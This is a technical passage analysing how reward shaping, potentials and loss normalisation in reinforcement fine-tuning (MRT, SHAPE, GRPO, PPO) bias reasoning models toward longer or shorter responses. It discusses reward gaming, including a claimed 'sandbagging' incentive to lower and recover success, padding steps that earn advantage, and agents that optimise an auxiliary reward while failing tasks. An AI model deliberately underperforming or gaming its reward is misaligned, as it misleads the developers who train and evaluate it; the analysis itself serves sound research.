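In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to models that think at length before answering. They divide the thinking at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. To measure progress, they interrupt the model after a stretch of thinking, tell it that time is up, and check how often its immediate answers are correct.

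With outcome rewards alone, a model can earn the reward even if some stretches of its response are not useful. Qu and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In responses with 41 to 45 stretches, accuracy did not rise steadily with each stretch and sometimes fell. Interrupting the model earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers often worked better than letting it continue.

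MRT adds a bonus for the change in success rate. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model thinks up to a random point. From there, it answers immediately in half of the continuations and keeps thinking in the other half. Comparing the two halves shows whether more thinking helped.

The bonuses over a response add up to the success rate after all the thinking minus the success rate before any of it. The final success rate equals the outcome reward on average, as long as telling the model that time is up doesn't change its accuracy. Equality on average is enough to preserve the ranking of policies, because the objective is an expected return. This holds for the total bonus but not for every update, because the paper's objective also credits each stretch of thinking with only its own change in success rate.

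Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose modestly:

| Starting model | Before | Outcome reward only | With a length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | not tested | 47.1 |

The paper correctly describes the gain as two to three times that of outcome-only training, but this amounts to about one extra percentage point. MRT also needed about a third fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, although its bonus does not penalize length. One possible reason is that half of the continuations train the model to answer from incomplete thinking. The explicit length penalty lowered accuracy by almost 4 points.

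### Whether setbacks pay

*SHAPE* criticises MRT for rewarding a model that recovers from setbacks of its own making. It writes MRT's advantage for a segment that starts in state $s_k$ as

$$R + \alpha\big(R - \Phi(s_k)\big)$$

A segment that starts from a low potential and leads to a correct answer gets a large bonus. *SHAPE* concludes that a model could raise its reward by repeatedly lowering its own chance of success and then recovering, and calls this sandbagging.

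The criticism does not apply to the bonus that Qu and colleagues define. If the success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then returns to 0.6, the changes of −0.4 and +0.4 cancel.

Intermediate potentials cancel in a sum of changes but not in a sum of the formula in *SHAPE*, although *SHAPE* says they do. In a correct response, a segment that starts at 0.6 gets $0.4\alpha$ and one that starts at 0.2 gets $0.8\alpha$. A response that falls from 0.6 to 0.2 between two segments therefore totals $1.2\alpha$, while one whose segments both start at 0.6 totals $0.8\alpha$. If a developer used the formula as a reward and summed it over segments, this setback would increase the total reward.

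But the formula is an advantage, which weights the update for one segment's own tokens. In a correct response, the segment that causes the setback starts at a potential of 0.6, so it gets the same $0.4\alpha$ as a segment that keeps the potential steady, and only the recovery gets more. Subtracting $\Phi(s_k)$ does not change the average update, because $\Phi(s_k)$ is the same whichever segment the model writes next. The average update is therefore the ordinary update for the outcome reward, multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which discourages any segment that makes a correct answer less likely.

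*SHAPE* also reports an experiment that counted how often the potential fell from one segment to the next during training. Under MRT the count fluctuated and spiked late in training, while under *SHAPE* it declined steadily. This shows that MRT's progress was less even, but it doesn't show that the model caused setbacks to earn more reward. *SHAPE* penalises each measured fall directly, so one would expect fewer falls under it in any case.

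### Charging for length on purpose

The advantage that *SHAPE* itself uses for segment $k$ is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big)$$

where the factor $\gamma_k$ depends on the segment's length $L_k$:

$$\gamma_k = 1 - (1-\gamma_{\min})\,\min\left(1,\; L_k/L_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The developer chooses the reference length $L_{\text{ref}}$. In the main experiments $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.9, so the factor falls from 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 at the reference length and stays there for longer segments. Each response has a fixed number of segments, 8 or 16 depending on the model, so a longer response has longer segments.

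The formula gives a reward that is smaller than the plain difference in potential by $(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_{k+1})$. If a segment raises the potential from 0.6 to 0.7, its reward before multiplying by the weight $\alpha$ is 0.065 at half the reference length and 0.03 at the full reference length, instead of 0.1. A segment of half the reference length that raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.3 gets 0.085. The penalty for length is therefore small when the model is unlikely to succeed and grows as success becomes more likely.

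A response with no chance of success has zero potential, so it receives no length penalty. *SHAPE* reports that its models rarely reached the length limit, unlike those trained with GRPO, and attributes this to the penalty ending hopeless reasoning early. The penalty cannot do that directly when the potential is zero, so the effect must come from what the model learned on responses that had some chance of success.

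The table shows average accuracy and tokens per response over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

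*SHAPE* was about 3 points more accurate than GRPO and used 23 to 32% fewer tokens. It used only 10 to 11% fewer tokens than MRT, so MRT, which does not penalize length, achieved more than half of the saving over GRPO.

A further test supports the view that the charge shortens responses. Fixing the factor at 0.9 for all segments made responses 13% longer on AIME 2024 and 22% longer on AIME 2025. This setting charges short segments as heavily as long ones, so shortening a segment does not reduce its charge. Lowering $\gamma_{\min}$ to 0.7 cut token use by about another quarter, but *SHAPE* reports that performance collapsed. With that setting, a long segment that raises the chance of success from 5/8 to 7/8 receives a slightly negative reward.

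*SHAPE* proves a weaker guarantee than policy invariance. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5 (the experiments used 0.3), every correct response has a higher total reward than every incorrect one. The guarantee prevents a short wrong answer from scoring higher than a long right one, but a less reliable strategy can still have a higher average reward than a more reliable one.

The possible loss of accuracy is small in a simple case where two strategies have eight segments each and their potentials rise to their true success rates after the first segment. One strategy succeeds 80% of the time with segments of half the reference length, and the other uses segments of the full reference length. If the advantages are added up as in the proof in *SHAPE*, the longer strategy ranks first only if it succeeds more than about 81.2% of the time. The objective therefore favors halving the length here unless it lowers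 accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

### Remaining length as a potential

The length model of Zhang and colleagues predicts a discounted return in which each token costs $1-\gamma$. With $n$ tokens still to come, that return is

$$-(1-\gamma)\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\right) = -(1-\gamma^n)$$

This value is close to −1 when much text remains and rises to 0 at the end. The model learns to predict it by training on completed responses, whose lengths are already known, so nobody has to label the data.

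Zhang and colleagues describe two uses in reinforcement learning. A developer can add the per-token penalty to the objective, which then favours short responses, or freeze the trained model and use its prediction as a potential. The second use preserves the original optimum under the usual conditions on the final potential and the discount factor.

Using the predicted remaining length as a potential gives an immediate signal when the model starts a digression. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a token that raises the prediction from 100 tokens to 200 receives a shaping reward of −0.19. If the prediction proves right, each of the 200 tokens then receives 0.003. The discounted total of the response's shaping rewards is the same as it would have been without the digression.

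The discount factor $\gamma$ is easy to get wrong because it appears in both the length model and the shaping formula. If a developer copies 0.997 from the length model into the shaping formula of an undiscounted objective, a response whose length the model predicts perfectly earns 0.003 per token. A 1,000-token response then receives 3, three times the reward for a correct answer, so a signal meant to mark progress towards the end rewards longer responses. With an undiscounted objective, the developer should add the plain difference between successive predictions, which can still come from a length model trained with 0.997.

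Zhang and colleagues have not trained a language model with either method. A frozen potential could help an algorithm learn which tokens lead to long continuations, but not whether those continuations are useful. Until the outcome reward arrives, an early wrong answer looks like as much progress as an early right one.

Their experiments instead use the predictions while a finished model writes, making tokens with shorter predicted continuations more likely. On AIME 2025, this shortened a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average response from 6,595 tokens to 5,611, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. A version of the same model trained with a length penalty scored 51.3% at 5,599 tokens. The competition has 30 problems, so the two shortened versions differ by less than one problem. Steering the finished model does let a user choose a different length without training it again.

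## How training algorithms can bring length effects back

Even when a reward is neutral, a training algorithm can favour long or short responses through the way it turns rewards into a weight for each token.

### Shaping as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods make each sampled token more or less likely in proportion to its weight. In the simplest version, the weight of the token at step $t$ is $G_t$, the sum of all rewards from that step onward. Undiscounted shaping with a final potential of zero changes this weight to

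$$G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

because the later potentials cancel. The subtracted number is the same whichever token $a$ the model writes next, so it has no effect on the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\Phi(s)\big] = \Phi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

A number with this property is called a *baseline*. Shaping therefore changes neither the optimum nor the expected update at any stage of training.

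The choice of potential does change the noise. Suppose a partial response has a 90% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0. The average squared weight is 0.9 without a baseline, 0.09 with a potential of 0.9, and 3.7 with a potential of −1. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to chip design, likewise notes that a potential correlated with the return reduces variance, while an unrelated one increases it.

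### Shaping as a change to the critic

PPO also trains a *critic*, a model $V$ that estimates the return still to come from each state. The critic's one-step error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the token written in state $s_t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these errors into an estimate of the advantage:

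$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisy but correct on average. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the next reward and the critic's predictions for the current and next states, so it is less noisy but wrong wherever the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues stress that lowering $\lambda$ causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas lowering $\gamma$ in an undiscounted task causes bias even with a perfect critic.

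Shaping changes the one-step error to

$$r_t + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

The temporal-difference error of the shaped task with critic $V$ equals that of the unshaped task with critic $V + \Phi$. The advantages therefore match for every $\lambda$, and so do the critic's training corrections. Once $V$ has learned the shaped values, it equals the original value function minus $\Phi$, so $V + \Phi$ equals the original value function.

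Wiewiora proved a version of this in 2003 for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. One learner receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts. The learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between the values in a state, as they do under most common rules. The result extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa. For tasks small enough for a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of shaping the reward.

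This limits what shaping can do for a language model. If training uses a critic, shaping can give it a better starting point, so it has less to learn. Li and colleagues warn that shaping can also give the critic harder targets, so they train without one. Without a critic, shaping can reduce noise if the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that follow it.

GRPO usually gets neither benefit, because it compares total rewards within a group. Shaping lowers every response's total by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

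### How an offset changes the speed of learning

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state does not change the optimum, but it changes the effective starting values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that in Q-learning, if all values start at $Q_0$, the first update raises an action's value only if its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_0$. The starting values can therefore keep a helpful potential from guiding learning.

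In a 25-by-25 grid world, the paper used the exact optimal values as the potential. With starting values of −1 or 1, the agent still had not converged after 100,000 steps. With a starting value of 0 it converged quickly but with some instability, which a starting value of 0.01 removed. In another experiment with a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps with just one of the tested offsets for each starting value, the one the theory predicted.

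Large offsets can cause problems where episodes end. In a version with a reward of −1 per move, the recommended offset was about −20, so the step into any final state earned a large positive shaping reward. Some runs learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

The effect is less predictable with neural networks, whose estimates for unvisited states change during training. On the mountain-car task, only two of the tested offsets gave reliable solutions, one of which compensated for the penalty of −1 per step. On a pole-balancing task, all offsets of zero or below worked well.

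Scaling the potential cannot replace an offset. When the only reward is at the goal, too large a potential can make reaching the goal look worse than expected, because the last step subtracts the potential.

### When λ is below 1

An offset in the potential acts like an error in the critic, so it can affect length until the critic adapts. Suppose the critic's estimate is wrong by $e(s)$ in each state, with no error at the end and no discounting. Substituting this into the formula for the advantage shows that the estimate is off by

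$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\big[e(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,e(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \dots\big]$$

The first term is a baseline, so it doesn't bias the gradient. The other terms depend on what the model writes, and they disappear for every possible error only if $\lambda = 1$.

Suppose the critic overestimates every unfinished response by 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The stop token's advantage is then 0.3 too low, while the advantage of a token 50 places earlier is only 0.02 too low. The update therefore discourages stopping, even though the reward does not depend on length. A critic that underestimates by the same amount encourages stopping.

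*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a length collapse caused by a more complicated error. The researchers trained a model on competition mathematics with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a rule-based grader whose scores did not appear to depend on length. Responses still became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues had started the critic as a copy of a reward model, as is common. Reward models are trained to score finished responses and tend to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's estimates rose along each response. Nearly every token therefore looked like an improvement, and early tokens accumulated more of these apparent improvements than late ones. They conclude that the inflated advantages of early tokens favoured short responses. This conclusion is plausible but not fully explained, because long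 responses have early tokens too.

The final reward also barely affects the beginning of a long response. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its weight falls to 0.6% over 100 tokens, and *VAPO* (2025) points out that updates then depend almost entirely on the critic's biased estimates. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) shows that in a finite episode, the longest available estimate receives all the weight that would have gone to estimates extending past the end. With ten tokens left, about 63% of the weight is on the observed outcome. The balance between noise and bias therefore changes with the remaining length.

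Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on responses from a fixed model before reinforcement learning began. They also used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy. Together, these repairs raised the score on the AIME competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

### Using a potential difference as the advantage

MRT, SHAPE and process advantage verifiers use $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ directly as part of a token's or step's weight, without adding the later differences. This amounts to setting $\lambda = 0$ with $\Phi$ as the critic.

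If $\Phi$ is exactly the current policy's expected return, the difference plus the immediate reward is correct on average, because its average equals the action's value minus the state's value. This isn't guaranteed for any other potential. At $\lambda = 0$, the error formula reduces to $e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$, and the next state's error stays with the token that led there.

For example, a response might have a true success rate of 0.6. A padding step leaves that rate unchanged but raises the estimate from 0.60 to 0.65. With ordinary shaping, the padding step earns 0.05 and later steps lose an extra 0.05, so the padding gains nothing. If the algorithm uses the change in the estimate as the advantage, the padding step keeps its 0.05. Stopping before the padding would have had an average advantage of zero, so the update favours padding.

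Even an exact potential becomes outdated as soon as the policy changes. Keeping the outcome reward in the update limits the damage from a wrong potential but does not remove it.

Some recent papers acknowledge this limitation. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, applies a potential difference at the response level under GRPO's normalisation. It uses policy invariance to justify the form of its signal, but does not claim that the guarantee holds for the full method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) similarly treats shaping as a guide to designing a good local signal, because it has no access to the true values.

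### Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO's standard loss averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token in a response of $|y|$ tokens has a weight of $\hat A/|y|$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identifies this division as a source of length bias. If a correct response has an advantage of 1, each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.01 when the response has 100 tokens and 0.001 when it has 1,000. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, its tokens get the same weights with a minus sign. The update therefore reinforces tokens in short correct responses most strongly and penalises tokens in long wrong ones least.

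Leaving aside clipping and the standard deviation, and treating the group's average reward $b$ as fixed, the average update is the one for a response-level reward of

$$\frac{R(y) - b}{|y|}$$

Suppose two strategies both succeed half the time and use 500 tokens when they succeed. When they fail, the first uses 500 tokens and the second uses 5,000. With $b = 0.5$, the first has an average reward of zero and the second has an average reward of $0.25/500 - 0.25/5000 = 0.00045$, so training favours the second because its failures are longer.

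The division can also favour a less accurate strategy for a while. If the model in the running example almost always writes C, the average success rate $b$ is close to 0.7. Strategy A then gets $0.1/4 = 0.025$ and strategy B gets $0.2/10 = 0.02$. B gets more than A only once $b$ passes about 0.73.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they list, including the widely used libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl. PPO's published formula does not include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by it makes no difference.

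Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of response length and also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. Responses grew under both methods as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On test problems, its accuracy was similar and its wrong answers were much shorter. Because the two methods differ in both respects, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the correction makes the updates noisier.

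Nohara and colleagues also found that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's averaging. An alternative, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens in long and short responses get equal weight.

Length bias does not explain every difference between training on correct responses and training on wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on one kind at a time, then repeated the comparison with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same performance trends.

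Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues overlook the numerator of the average, which also grows with length because it sums over more tokens. The objection holds for the value of the loss, but the weight on each token still shrinks as the response gets longer. Fatemi and colleagues' own analysis of two equally successful responses finds that the shorter one usually gets stronger reinforcement, because of the same ratio of lengths.

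### Positive and negative rewards in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO itself shortens responses when rewards are positive and lengthens them when rewards are negative. Their analysis assumes that:

- the only reward, $r$, comes at the last token, and there is no discounting;
- the loss is an average over the response's $T$ tokens;
- the critic's one-step errors before the last token are at most $\epsilon$ in size;
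- the last error, $R = r - V(s_{T-1})$, has the same sign as $r$.

Each one-step error contributes to the advantages of all earlier tokens, with weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on. For a long response, these weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$ for the last error, so the average loss is roughly

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} \quad\text{plus an error of order}\quad \frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}$$

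With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R = -0.5$, the main term is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.005 at 2,000. The loss is lower for longer failures and for shorter successes. At $\lambda = 1$, the main term is $-R$ at any length.

To test this, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew. They also trained the model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved between 16% and 38% of the time. Accuracy rose and responses became shorter in all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. Training the 7B version on eight solvable problems also shortened its responses, from an average of 5,249 tokens to 3,149, without reducing average accuracy.

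The experiments fit the theory, but the link between loss and length is weak evidence that the loss made responses longer. The formula divides by $T$, so the loss would fall with length no matter why the responses grew. Without that division, the main term becomes $-R/(1-\lambda)$, which does not depend on length. This part of the result comes from averaging the loss, as in the analysis by Liu and colleagues, not from PPO's published objective.

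The assumptions are also strong. On problems that always earn −0.5, an accurate critic would predict −0.5 throughout, and $R$ would be zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic lags behind because it starts near zero and training discourages large changes. The error bound does not shrink with length, so at 10,000 tokens and $R = -0.5$, the main term is sure to exceed the bound only if the critic's estimate changes by less than about 0.00005 per token.

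Fatemi and colleagues advise against $\lambda = 1$ because critic errors can then grow with length and make training unstable. Yuan and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 1$ for the critic but still use 0.95 for the policy, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems. The reward gave no signal, so only the KL penalty remained. Responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because the penalty favours short responses.

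### Standardising rewards within a group

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a negligible bonus into a strong preference for length. Suppose two responses to a prompt are both wrong, one has 1,000 tokens and the other 2,000, and each token earns a bonus of 0.00001. The total bonuses are 0.01 and 0.02. After standardisation, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if only the longer response had been correct. Making the bonus ten times smaller changes almost nothing. A bonus too small to make a wrong answer score higher than a right one can therefore still control training on prompts where every answer is wrong.

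Standardising each step's reward and then adding up the results can also bring length effects back when the model chooses the number of steps, because each extra step adds its reward minus the average, as with the per-step baseline in PURE. *SocialRL* (2026) uses this method for conversations with a fixed number of turns, where the subtracted average depends only on how many turns remain and is therefore a baseline. It proves that the update approaches the correct direction as the group grows. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) standardises over all steps in a group but adds each result only to that step's advantage, so nothing accumulates over later steps.

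*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly standardisation can interact with a reward that looks safe. Agents doing text-based tasks had to predict their next observation, and each step earned 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. Rises and falls in accuracy cancel over an episode, so these rewards could alter its total by at most 0.1, while success on ALFWorld's household tasks earned 10.

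The algorithm standardised the rewards of up to 200 steps together and never used the episode total. In groups where every attempt failed, the prediction rewards could supply most of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled that variation up to a standard deviation of one. All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the standardisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, because standardisation cancels the reduction.

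The shaping theorem did not cover this reward, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions and did not end at zero. The experiment still shows that a bounded return does not guarantee a safe update. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward, but no version of the reward measurably improved on that level.
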